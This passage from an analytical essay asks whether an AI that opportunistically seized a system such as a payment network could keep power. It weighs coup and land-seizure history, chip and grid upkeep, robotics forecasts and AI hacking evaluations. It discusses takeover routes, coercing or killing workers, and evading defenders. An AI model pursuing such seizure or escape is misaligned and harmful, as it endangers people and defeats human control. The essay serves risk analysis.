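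Its goals could still change without any such motive. The essay from Redwood Research describes two ways this might happen after training. An AI that used to want reward might see strong evidence that nobody will reward it any more, and reinterpret its old goal as a means to long-term survival. Or a few copies might acquire long-term goals, by reflection or by accident, and spread them to later copies through a shared memory. The essay calls this second process a "memetic disease" and describes it as particularly plausible, but gives no example. In the payment system, a few far-sighted copies could convert the rest this way, but they would have to do so before the first slow threat became impossible to stop.

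The critics might also say that this argument assumes an AI that will rarely exist, one that can take over a payment system and survive the first response but can't plan a few years ahead. An AI that capable may well be able to plan that far ahead too.

An AI capable of seizing power would plausibly also be able to plan far ahead, but *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* finds the case that it would care about the distant future "somewhat hazier". An AI could write an excellent 20-year plan for anyone who asked, yet look only a year ahead when pursuing its own goals. If the critics are right that such AIs will be rare, it is because most AIs capable of seizing power will also care about the long run, and those AIs could have planned the takeover properly from the start.

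## What coups and land seizures show about holding power

People have seized land and governments many times, sometimes after years of preparation and sometimes because a chance came up. We can use these cases to ask whether they lose power mainly in the first response or in the years afterwards, and whether those who planned ahead keep it for longer. If most losses come early and planning makes little difference, an opportunistic takeover has a better chance of lasting than the critics think.

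### Taking land and keeping it

A state that wants a neighbour's land can take a small piece and hope the neighbour will accept the loss rather than fight. Political scientists call this a *fait accompli*. Since the First World War, states have gained land this way about nine times as often as by threats, according to figures in *Salami Tactics*, a 2021 article on how states expand without starting a major war.

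Earlier studies concluded that conquest had almost stopped by the mid-1970s. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), the political scientist Dan Altman used more complete data and found that attempts to conquer parts of states, unlike attempts to conquer whole ones, had remained far more common than those studies recognised.

Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often taken a small area and tried to avoid war, increasingly choosing places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman argues that taking such places is less likely to provoke a war but still a gamble.

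Those who seize land pick territory that its owner may not fight for, so their record probably makes holding what was seized look easier than it would be for an AI. A government would probably respond to losing its payment system more as it would to an invasion than to the loss of an empty island.

About a third of states that lose land by fait accompli don't try to take it back at once. They tend to hold back when the land isn't vital to them, and when they expect waiting to bring a better settlement or help them deal with a more pressing threat. Most of those that do respond at once succeed. In those cases, the seizer has typically underestimated how much the owner cares about the land and overestimated its own support abroad. It expected an easy conquest, and gives up when keeping the land is harder than it expected. These figures imply that at least roughly a third of seizures fail at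 the owner's first response.

In April 1982, Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory with about 1,800 inhabitants and fewer than 100 marines to defend them. It expected Britain to protest and then negotiate. Instead, Britain sent a fleet, and the Argentine garrison surrendered ten weeks after the invasion. The government had planned to invade later in the year but moved the date forward after a confrontation on the island of South Georgia. Waiting would have helped it, because the southern winter would have made a British landing much harder, and Britain had already agreed to sell one of the two aircraft carriers it used to retake the islands.

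Pakistan prepared more carefully but still could not hold the territory it seized. In the winter of 1998–99, its troops secretly crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian soldiers had left for the season. The posts overlooked an important supply road. The planners did not expect a large counterattack, but India discovered the troops in May and attacked with artillery and aircraft. By late July, Pakistan had withdrawn, partly under American pressure.

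Pervez Musharraf, the general behind that operation, did much better with a coup. In October 1999, Pakistan's prime minister tried to dismiss him while he was flying home from Sri Lanka. Officers loyal to Musharraf took over the government within hours, and he stayed in power for almost nine years. The officers had probably considered a coup before, but they had far less time to prepare this one than the Kargil operation. The strength of the opposition mattered more than preparation time. Musharraf had to fight the Indian army at Kargil, but he already commanded the only army that could have stopped the coup.

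Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 also began quickly. Vladimir Putin later said he gave the order at the end of an all-night meeting, just after Ukraine's president had fled Kyiv. Russia already had thousands of troops at its naval base on the peninsula, and Ukraine's new government was in no condition to fight. Russia annexed Crimea within a month and still held it ten years later.

Supplying Crimea and connecting it to Russia took much longer than seizing it. Ukraine blocked the canal that had supplied about 85% of Crimea's fresh water, and Russia reopened it only after launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. Russia also spent years building a bridge to the peninsula. It could take Crimea without first solving either problem, but had to plan years ahead afterwards.

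### When the loser is short-sighted too

Those who seize power or land may not need much foresight if their opponents also lack it. *Salami Tactics* describes how a state can gain territory through a series of small seizures, each too minor for the owner to fight over. An owner that looked far enough ahead might fight over the first piece of land to avoid losing the tenth, but many owners prefer to avoid a war now. The seizing state also doesn't need to plan the whole series in advance, because it can take one piece, see what happens, and take another when a chance comes up.

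The article uses a simple model in which a state decides whether to take something, and its rival then decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate. The rival should accept the loss if retaliating would cost more than the present and future influence it could expect to save. Suppose retaliation costs 10, the lost land is worth 4, and retaliation could save another 20 worth of land if the seizer is going to keep expanding. If retaliation is certain to work, the rival should accept the loss when it puts the chance of further expansion below 30%, since 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10. If retaliation has only a 50% chance of working, that threshold rises to 80%.

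Whoever seizes power therefore has good reason to appear to want nothing more. An opportunistic AI might really want nothing more for now, but it would have trouble convincing anyone. People who had just lost their payment system to an AI would probably expect it to take something else next, and the more they expected that, the more they would be willing to sacrifice to remove it.

### Surviving after a coup

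Roughly half of coups also fail at the start, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024), a doctoral thesis on how rulers gain and extend power. Leaders who break the rules to stay in office succeed more often. Zhu calls this an "autocoup" and counts 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded.

For years after taking power in a coup, leaders remain at high risk of losing it. Zhu's survival figures exclude leaders who lasted less than 180 days, which removes many who lost power in the first response to the coup. Even among the rest, most were out of power within five years.

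| Years since the coup | Leaders still in office | Average yearly rate of departure since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 154 | |
| 5 | 61 | 17% |
| 10 | 32 | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 8% |

These rates include retirements, natural deaths, and some leaders who drop out of the count only because the data end. The rate of departure falls over time, but it could do so even if no leader became safer, because the leaders at highest risk tend to leave first. Suppose half of all new leaders face a 30% risk of leaving power each year and the other half face 5%. The average risk is 17.5% in the first year, but among those who remain it falls to about 9% in the sixth year and 6% in the eleventh. Lock-in requires the risk to keep falling for the same leader, and the table can't show whether it did.

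Leaders who extended their own rule stayed for an average of 9.4 years after their legitimate terms should have ended, compared with 6.6 years for coup leaders after their coups. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their risk of removal once Zhu accounted for the type of regime, the economy and political violence. The longer average stay may therefore not be a result of preparation, even though leaders who want to stay on often spend years weakening the courts and parliament first.

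Leaders were less likely to lose power when the economy was growing faster than it had in recent years. If good economic performance does protect leaders, an AI that ran the payment system well might gain some safety without thinking about its enemies.

A forceful seizure can itself discourage challengers, without the leader having to plan for that effect. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, studied 773 people who took control of non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016. They estimate that leaders who had overthrown a whole regime were three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who rose through an irregular reshuffle inside the old one. They argue that every dictator claims to be strong and rivals can't easily tell who is bluffing, but a leader who has just defeated the previous regime has already proved it.

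However, Sudduth and Bell find that it protects a leader only from challengers who would have to defeat the leader's supporters, as in a rebellion, and that it fades after about eight or nine years. By then, the leader may depend on quite different supporters. It gives no clear protection from assassins, foreign armies or the leader's own colleagues. Of the 270 leaders in their data whom opponents forced out, members of their own regimes removed 102, and assassins or foreign states removed another 43.

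An AI that entered a payment system through a software flaw would have shown only that it could find the flaw. If it then survived a determined attempt to remove it, potential challengers would have more reason to think it was strong.

When a usurper falls, the people who originally lost power often don't get it back. The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse reports in *Paths to Power*, an Al Majalla review of a book on dictatorships, that around a third of dictatorships end in a coup and only around a quarter in an election. In a country with repeated coups, each general may last only a few years while the army rules for decades. The Al Said family has ruled Oman since about 1744, and it stayed in power in 1970 when one member overthrew his father with the family's support. A succession of AI systems could keep humans out of power in the same way.

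### Coups without a plan for governing

Many people who take over a country seem to have given little thought to what they will do with it. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018), reviewed by Grzymala-Busse, draws on data about 280 dictatorships that began between 1945 and 2010, about 45% of them through coups. It gives several examples of poor preparation. The leaders of Iraq's 1968 coup had no clear idea how to run a government from day to day. Sudan's plotters in 1958 had made few plans for the aftermath. In Mauritania in 2008, the plotters carried out the coup quickly and efficiently but had evidently not thought much about who should sit on the new ruling council. Sometimes more than one plotter expects to become the new leader.

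Many dictatorships collapse within a year or two, but none of these three did. Sudan's generals ruled for six years. The leader of Mauritania's coup won an election the following year and left office only in 2019. In Iraq, the regime lasted 35 years, until the American invasion of 2003. These cases show that plotters can neglect governing and still keep power for a long time. Geddes and colleagues mention them as examples of poor planning, though, so we can't use them to estimate how often unprepared plotters keep power.

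The Iraqi plotters had thought harder about their rivals than about administration. Their party, the Ba'ath, had seized power in February 1963 and lost it nine months later. For the 1968 coup they needed help from two officers outside the party, and they removed both from power within two weeks. A critic could fairly say that planning for rivals was the foresight that mattered, and that they could learn to run a ministry later.

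Muammar Qaddafi's 1969 coup in Libya also looks more opportunistic than it was. He took over the country with a small number of allies and 48 rounds of ammunition, according to Al Majalla, but the plotters had been conspiring for years and struck while the king was abroad. Qaddafi then ruled for 42 years, until rebels overthrew him with the help of NATO air strikes. The case is better evidence that someone can seize power from a weak position than that they can hold it without planning. Once Qaddafi controlled the government, he could use its army, police and oil revenue to defend himself. An AI that seized money, computers or weapons might similarly gain the means to hold power.

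Careful planners don't always hold power longer, partly because some plan to give it up. Turkey's military high command prepared its 1980 coup in detail, and the generals voted on it beforehand. They also planned an orderly return to civilian rule, which began three years later. Their regime would count as short-lived in a comparison of how long rulers stayed in power, even though the generals did roughly what they had set out to do.

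Some coup leaders give up power and later retake it. Jerry Rawlings, a Ghanaian air force officer, seized power in June 1979, handed it to an elected government that September, and overthrew that government at the end of 1981. He then defeated three coup attempts and stayed in office until 2001. Giving up power in 1979 did him little lasting harm because he was still able to retake it.

### Parties and armies that came later

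The institutions that keep a dictatorship in power often don't exist when it begins. Al Majalla reports that dictatorships run through a dominant party last about twice as long as others. People may need the party's approval to get a job, go to university or travel, so they have a lot to lose by opposing it. A party also gives ambitious members a reason to wait their turn. In Zhu's data, the risk of removal was 3.2 times as high for leaders of military regimes as for leaders of dominant-party regimes, and 1.8 times as high for leaders of regimes built around one person.

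This complicates Zhu's finding that coming to power in a coup makes no significant difference. A general who spends five years building a party may end up in the safer group. Zhu compares leaders within the same type of regime, so the comparison could miss part of the benefit of building the party. A ruler who takes power without a plan and then builds a party is still planning ahead.

Rulers often build their parties late. Fidel Castro governed Cuba for six years before founding its Communist Party, and the party held no congress for another ten, according to Levitsky and Way's *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (2022). Of the 355 dictatorships they count since 1900, 20 came from violent social revolutions, in which a mass movement from outside the state overthrows the government and then tries to remake society. About 71% of these revolutionary regimes survived for at least 30 years,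 compared with 19% of the others. If the risk of falling were constant, it would be about 1.1% a year for the revolutionary regimes and 5.4% for the others.

The difference remains after accounting for wealth, economic growth, oil and regime type. Among dictatorships run by parties, the revolutionary ones were still less than half as likely as the others to collapse in any given year.

Yet these regimes usually start out weak, and their leaders often behave as if they didn't care about keeping power. When the Bolsheviks took over in Russia in 1917, they had almost no forces outside the big cities. An insecure new government would normally look for allies, but revolutionaries tend to confiscate property, attack religious institutions and threaten their neighbours. Levitsky and Way argue that a simple desire for power cannot explain such risky behaviour. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led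 to a civil or foreign war.

Levitsky and Way think those wars made the surviving regimes last. Leaders who faced a common enemy stayed united. They built strong armies and security services staffed by people who had fought beside them, and destroyed organisations that might later have opposed them. Governments that softened their policies to avoid a war, as in Algeria and Bolivia, tended to survive at first but be less stable later.

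The history of the revolutionaries' armies supports the view that reacting to threats can be enough to hold power. The revolutionaries built these armies because they were under attack, and the same armies later protected them from threats they had not foreseen. Stalin had ordered the removal of existing defences, and in 1941 he ignored repeated warnings of an imminent German invasion. The Soviet Union lost huge areas of land within weeks, but the regime survived for another 50 years.

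But a regime has to survive the war first. Four of the 20 revolutionary regimes fell to armed enemies within about five years: those in Finland in 1918, Hungary in 1919, Cambodia in 1979 and Afghanistan in 2001. Levitsky and Way include these four in their averages and also searched for revolutionary governments that had collapsed within a year, so omitted failures do not explain the durability they found. Something other than war could still explain why the surviving regimes lasted, since a movement strong enough to win a revolution may also be strong enough to survive what follows.

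Afghanistan also shows how patient opponents can be. After the United States and its Afghan allies drove out the Taliban in 2001, the Taliban kept fighting until they retook the country in 2021. Anyone holding power there who expected the Taliban to give up after a few years would have made a serious mistake.

Lenin and Mao cared a great deal about the distant future, though they were often wrong about it. Levitsky and Way cite research suggesting that a strong ideology lengthens people's time horizons. People who are sure their cause will eventually win are willing to give up benefits now. So revolutionary regimes are better evidence for the critics' narrower claim, that a holder of power must care what happens years from now, than for the claim that it must predict its opponents' moves.

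### The foresight that every ruler had

A usurper who takes power without a plan has a strong reason to make one, because losing power may mean prison or death. The Iraqi plotters removed their partners, Castro built a party, and Russia built a bridge to Crimea. All of them could plan after the seizure, however little they had planned before it. Their success is evidence that a seizer can do without a detailed plan at the start, but it is much weaker evidence that a seizer can hold power without ever looking beyond the current week.

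Rulers who know they are dying are an imperfect comparison for such an AI. They have little future of their own to protect, but they usually have children or allies who expect to outlive them and who will do the planning. A government in which no one cared about next year would be a better comparison, but there is no obvious historical example.

Human usurpers can also rely on other people's habits. Geddes and colleagues point out that after a seizure of power, the courts, police and civil service often keep many of the staff the old rulers hired. Most of them keep doing their jobs, whoever is in charge. Farmers keep growing food and engineers keep the power stations running because they and their families need food and electricity. People would have much less reason of their own to keep an AI's data centres working.

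## Whether AI systems could keep running without human help

Even if nobody tried to take the payment system back, the AI would have to keep its machines working. Chips fail, cooling pumps wear out, and power stations need fuel and repairs. Upkeep is therefore a way to examine how much foresight holding power requires when there are no opponents. Nobody chooses when a chip will fail, and engineers know roughly how long most equipment lasts.

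### What needs replacing, and when

A machine's lifetime determines when the AI will need a replacement, but how far ahead it must plan depends on how long the replacement takes to get. If a chip will fail in six years and a supplier can deliver another in six months, the AI can wait five and a half years before ordering it. If it first has to build a chip factory, it must start much sooner.

Electricity is the most urgent need. Operators, fuel suppliers and repair crews keep the grid running from hour to hour. If they all stopped work, one pessimistic estimate is that the grid would collapse within days, or two weeks at most. Chips last much longer. The research group AI Impacts puts the lifetime of GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, at about five to seven years.

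Factories and mines take the longest to replace. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. New mines often take more than a decade from discovery to production, though much of that time goes to permits and financing, which an AI in power might skip. The AI could stock up on some spare parts, such as fuses, in an afternoon, but electricity companies have recently waited two years or more for large transformers.

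| What the AI needs | How long it lasts | Time to get more | Planning horizon needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | two weeks at most without workers | none, if workers stay | days |
| Large transformers | decades | two years or more | two years or more |
| Chips, if factories are running | 5–7 years | several months | several months |
| Chips, if the AI must build a factory | 5–7 years | about four years | about four years |
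| Minerals from a new mine | until the deposit runs out | often over ten years | often over ten years |

These horizons are rough and assume that the AI has no spares. Its needs also depend on how long it tries to stay in power. It needs little more than electricity to outlast the first response, but to last a decade it has to replace most of its chips. If chips fail at random after an average of six years, only about 19% of the originals will still work after ten years, and 4% after 20. To last indefinitely, it needs working factories and mines.

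An AI that cares only about the coming year would never build a chip factory, even as its existing chips failed, because whenever it considered building one, the costs would fall within the year and the first new chips would arrive later. An AI that gives some weight to later years might build one if the return were high enough. At a yearly discount factor of 0.5, chips that arrive in four years are worth a sixteenth of chips today, so the factory would have to return 16 times its cost. At 0.9, it would have to return only about 1.5 times its cost.

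Upkeep requires little skill at prediction, because a maintenance manual contains most of the necessary forecasts. The need for upkeep therefore mainly supports the critics' narrower claim about caring what happens years from now.

### A takeover that kills the workers

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, the AI would probably not survive either, because people run the power stations, make the spare parts and build the chips. Each step in making advanced chips depends on a few companies around the world, whose engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience. Other organisations have found it hard to copy these companies.

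A clever AI might work out how to keep itself running without people, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of success without trying, and that killing everyone first would mean risking its future on untested skills. If it did test them, people would have a good chance of noticing, because it is easier to tell whether an AI is running a chip factory or its own electricity grid than whether it is hiding its true goals.

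The AI could instead persuade or force the necessary people to work for it until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, carefully chosen group, because specialists in many countries would need to cooperate. One reader complained that the essay didn't seriously try to solve these problems from the AI's point of view, and so missed obvious ways to make them easier.

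AI Impacts also accepts that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI without them wouldn't mind running out of chips in six years. It would also have less reason to kill everyone, since it would have less use for all the world's resources. But an opportunistic AI might still kill people for a more immediate reason, such as to stop them from interrupting its task. A blackout two weeks later would not deter it if the task would take only a day.

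Such an AI would soon lose power, but this would not leave people any better off. It would also have destroyed most of the value of what it had seized, since a payment system, for example, is useless when there is no one to pay.

### Rebuilding from scrap

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could survive the loss of the whole human economy. He imagines that everyone has died, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip, powered by a solar panel, and remotely operates two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also repair one another and build more robots from scavenged parts.

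Byrnes argues that the equipment would last long enough. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and he cites reports that GPUs can last for decades. The AI would have good reason to keep its chips cool and free of dust. It could find more chips in ordinary houses, and perhaps hundreds of millions in data centres. The robots would not have to be very good at first. Students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal when a person controls them.

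The AI would eventually have to make chips, which Byrnes expects to take a long time. But he thinks it could use a much simpler supply chain than today's, which people designed to make chips cheaply. For example, it could draw circuits with beams of electrons. This method is far too slow for most commercial production, but the machines are much easier to build than the most advanced ones in use, and the AI could fill enormous warehouses with them.

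A critic replied that the robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry, mainly because the power stations would fail. The two-week estimate for the grid comes from this reply. Byrnes answered that his AI used a solar panel, not the grid. Many home solar panels shut down in a power cut, but he thought a good electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire. The critic had overlooked the solar panel, and then agreed that the AI could rebuild, though "painfully and slowly". The critic still thought the first very capable AIs would need much more computing power than Byrnes assumed.

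That assumption matters a great deal, because if operating one robot took 10,000 good chips, the AI might run out of usable chips before it could make new ones. In a separate discussion of the same idea, another commenter suspected that each generation of improvised robots would be clumsier than the last, and that building them would wear out the original.

Suppose each robot in the first generation builds two others before it wears out, but the number built per robot falls by 20% with each generation. A thousand robots would become 2,000, then 3,200, then about 4,100, then about 4,200. After that the numbers would shrink until none were left. For the population to last, each robot has to leave more than one working successor on average, as with the copies of a computer worm. The AI could avoid the decline by finding better parts or improving its designs, and a very capable AI probably would,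 but it would have to do this before its best robots wore out.

Scavenging suits even a short-sighted AI, since it can use a chip as soon as it finds one. With few copies to run and plenty of chips in storage, it might last for decades. But chips can deteriorate even when unused, and scavenging doesn't produce new ones. To last longer, the AI would have to use some of its robots and electricity to rebuild an industry that might produce nothing for years. Byrnes's scenario therefore works best for a patient AI. It also starts after the human opponents have gone, so it doesn't show whether an AI could rebuild while people were attacking it.

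### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and industry, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep going without scavenging, the population would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make those into chips. The AIs would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, and might have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage electricity grids.

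Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. AI systems could become able to do all this work before anyone gave it to them, but she expects companies to automate their own production quickly once they can. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

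Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen. While writing about robotics, he had found that new machines take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier, he had expected small delivery robots to become common on pavements soon. The robots worked well and their maker grew, but they are still far from common.

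Cotra and Lee disagreed partly about whether robots are limited more by their hardware or their software. Cotra thinks poor AI is the bigger problem, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If so, better software could quickly make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. He conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

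Lee was also worried about repairs. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would be of little use. Suppose each repair takes another robot 40 hours. If robots break down after a week of continuous work, repairs will take up about 24% of all the hours they work. If they break down after a year, repairs will take up less than 0.5%. These figures leave out the labour of making the replacement motors.

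Knowledge of how to run the machines could be lost with the workers. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies would have trained AIs to do these jobs by then, because automating them is profitable. AIs might also become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

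An AI that had to relearn chip-making this way would need either plenty of time or plenty of spare chips. Lee's scenario takes decades, while AI Impacts puts the lifespan of GPUs at five to seven years. The AI would therefore probably have to learn the work while the specialists were still there, or make its chips last much longer.

Cotra also suggested less demanding milestones, such as an AI population that needs only 1,000 unskilled people, who wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that AIs would reach a milestone like this much earlier, but thought they would need far more people. He argued that robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there to do the rest, and that the same is true of telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. At one point he suggested tens of millions, though he was unsure of the number. Cotra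 guessed that AI systems need tens of millions of people today, and Lee agreed.

Robots might not be the only way for AI systems to keep running without human help. Cotra thinks that AIs much cleverer than people could direct laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thought such AIs would probably find a solution eventually but could take decades to develop it. This disagreement is harder to settle with evidence from today's factories, because it depends on what such AIs could invent.

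### Robots in 2026

Robot makers could probably increase production quickly if robots became useful enough. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and output was doubling every six months. The trend may not last, since most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. But if demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. The main bottlenecks would be new factories and the precise gears that robots need in their joints. Factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere.

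Lee suggested that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. If manufacturers made 10 million robots in 2031 and doubled output every year, they would have made more than 100 million by the end of 2034 and more than a billion by the end of 2037. That is somewhat faster than Lee expected, but it depends on very rapid growth and assumes that robots become capable enough by the end of 2027. However, Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the possibility that robots could speed up production by helping to build more robots.

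Tesla's experience suggests that the robots themselves are not ready. By September 2026 it was building several hundred of its Optimus humanoids a week, but their hands were breaking and their AI could not generalise, according to Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). A month later, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that it would start delivering robots to outside customers around the end of 2027. He said Tesla still had to improve the AI and the hands, and make sure that a robot didn't wear out after a month of use (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026). Lee and Cotra can therefore each point to a problem that Tesla hasn't solved.

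How long robots last matters as much as how many are made. Tesla is installing a production line designed to make a million robots a year. That line could sustain 10 million working robots if each lasted ten years, but only about 83,000 if each lasted a month.

Robots are also making progress on narrower tasks. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots that separate pieces of fabric in garment factories. Their maker says they succeed 97% of the time with one type of product and fabric. If a garment needed 20 such separations and the failures were independent, the robots would complete them all without a mistake only 54% of the time. A person nearby can easily fix the mistakes, but in a factory without people, another robot would have to do it.

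Robots have begun to do some of the upkeep that AI needs. Meta is testing robots that do repair work in its data centres, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*. The robots are slower than human technicians and work under supervision. One Meta worker thought that a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually take over up to 80% of the work in some jobs, but the AI would still need people to do the rest.

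None of this rules out Cotra's ten-year forecast, since AI could improve a lot in that time and robot output is growing fast. But an AI that seized power in 2026 would depend on people from the start.

### Ruling people who do the work

An AI might take power long before robots could replace human workers. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly keep firm control of the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. In the Asterisk debate, Lee said an AI could in theory run a whole society through workers with cameras and earpieces, ten years or more before robots could affordably do everything people do. He hoped people would not put up with it.

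To resist the AI, grid operators could cut power to its data centres and technicians could stop replacing failed chips. A general strike at the power stations would also hurt the strikers' families, but a strike at a data centre that served only the AI would hurt hardly anyone. The payment system would give the AI some protection, because the workers would need that system to receive their wages.

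The AI could respond to an open strike as it happened, by offering more money or making threats. Slower resistance would be harder for a short-sighted AI to counter. If senior engineers stopped training apprentices, for example, the factories might run normally for years and then fail as the engineers retired.

The fewer workers the AI needed, the more easily it could control them. It could pay 1,000 essential workers $1 million a year each, or $1 billion in total, or it could watch and threaten them individually. Paying 10 million workers that much would cost $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of the world's yearly output. The AI would probably need governments and companies to help manage so many people, and they might turn against it. Cotra warns that once AI systems need only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough for a takeover.

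Dependence would also give the AI a reason to keep people alive, but only those whose work it expected to need within its planning horizon. An AI that looked only a month ahead would have this reason to protect grid operators and the people who supply their food, but not engineers whose chips it would need in five years.

This protection could end before people noticed. In a later 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes between when machines can just manage a sector's work without people and when removing people would increase output. Between these two points, an AI could survive without people but might lose most of its production if it killed them. After the second, it would have no economic reason to keep them.

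The need for upkeep strengthens the critics' case against an AI that has lost its human workers and wants to keep power indefinitely. Even without enemies, it would have to make sacrifices now to have chips and factories years later. The critics' case is weaker if people keep working. Chip companies already build factories years in advance because they expect to make a profit, so an AI could buy chips from them every month and might keep power for a decade without planning that far ahead itself.

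The companies would have to believe, though, that the AI would still be paying them when the next factory opened. If they expected a short-sighted AI to confiscate the factory once it was finished, they would have little reason to build it. The AI might not notice their decision until it tried to order more chips several years later.

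## How far ahead present AI systems plan and whether their gains last

The best-known tests of AI agents measure how well they finish long or difficult tasks when nobody is trying to stop them. An AI that held a payment system would face opponents every day. The incidents of 2026, in which agents gained control of computers and people then took it back, are closer to this, but the agents made little effort to keep control.

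### What the length of a task measures

METR hires skilled people to do software engineering and research tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If two people succeeded, one in two hours and the other in eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time.

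GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 50 minutes and o3 had one of nearly two hours. Over those years the horizon doubled about every seven months, but it has since grown faster. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the current doubling time at four months, and a fellow forecaster put it at four and a half. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, or growing eightfold each year, it would go from eight hours to about 6,000 hours, which is three years of full-time work for a person, in a little over three years.

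Such a model still might not stop a rival force that takes three years to build. The time horizon measures how long a task takes people, while the AI may finish it in minutes. A task can also take a person all day simply because it has many steps, each obvious once the one before is done. And a faulty program doesn't change its behaviour to thwart whoever is repairing it, whereas people trying to recover a seized payment system would change theirs to thwart the AI. Kokotajlo calls the trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, which is a much narrower question than whether AI could hold power.

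A 50% success rate is also far too low for a holder of power. Suppose an AI had to complete one difficult task every week to keep control of the payment system, and would lose it after a single failure. With an 80% chance of success each week, it would have about 1 chance in 110,000 of lasting a year. With 98%, it would have a 35% chance, and with 99.9%, a 95% chance. A real holder could survive some failures and try again, but it would still need to be much more reliable than these measurements usually describe.

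The measure is also least reliable for long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that even its updated set of tasks contains relatively few that the latest models could not do. Models have improved a good deal since then.

Even so, long tasks require some of the same skills as holding power. An agent has to stay with a plan, notice its mistakes and try something else when a step fails. A model that can do this on tasks that would take a person a day could probably handle many of the short contests that would follow a seizure of power.

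### Networks that nobody was defending

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar measure for hacking. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Newer models have already beaten the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

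AISI also builds simulated company networks for AI agents to attack. One of them requires 32 steps to get from a first foothold to complete control. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated network in every run they completed. That network had strong protections, but nobody was defending it during the attacks, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start.

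The lack of defenders matters even for seizing control. AISI says its networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and that agents face no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent that triggers an alarm at step 3 can therefore still reach step 32. If defenders had a 5% chance at each step of noticing the agent and cutting it off, an agent that could otherwise complete all 32 steps would succeed only 19% of the time. The tests also stop when the agent gains control, so they don't cover the difficulties of keeping it.

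Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* treats some of the relevant skills separately and compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack on Hugging Face.

| Type of test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Breaking into real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Breaking into real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
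| Breaking into real systems, hardest | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying out a whole attack | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

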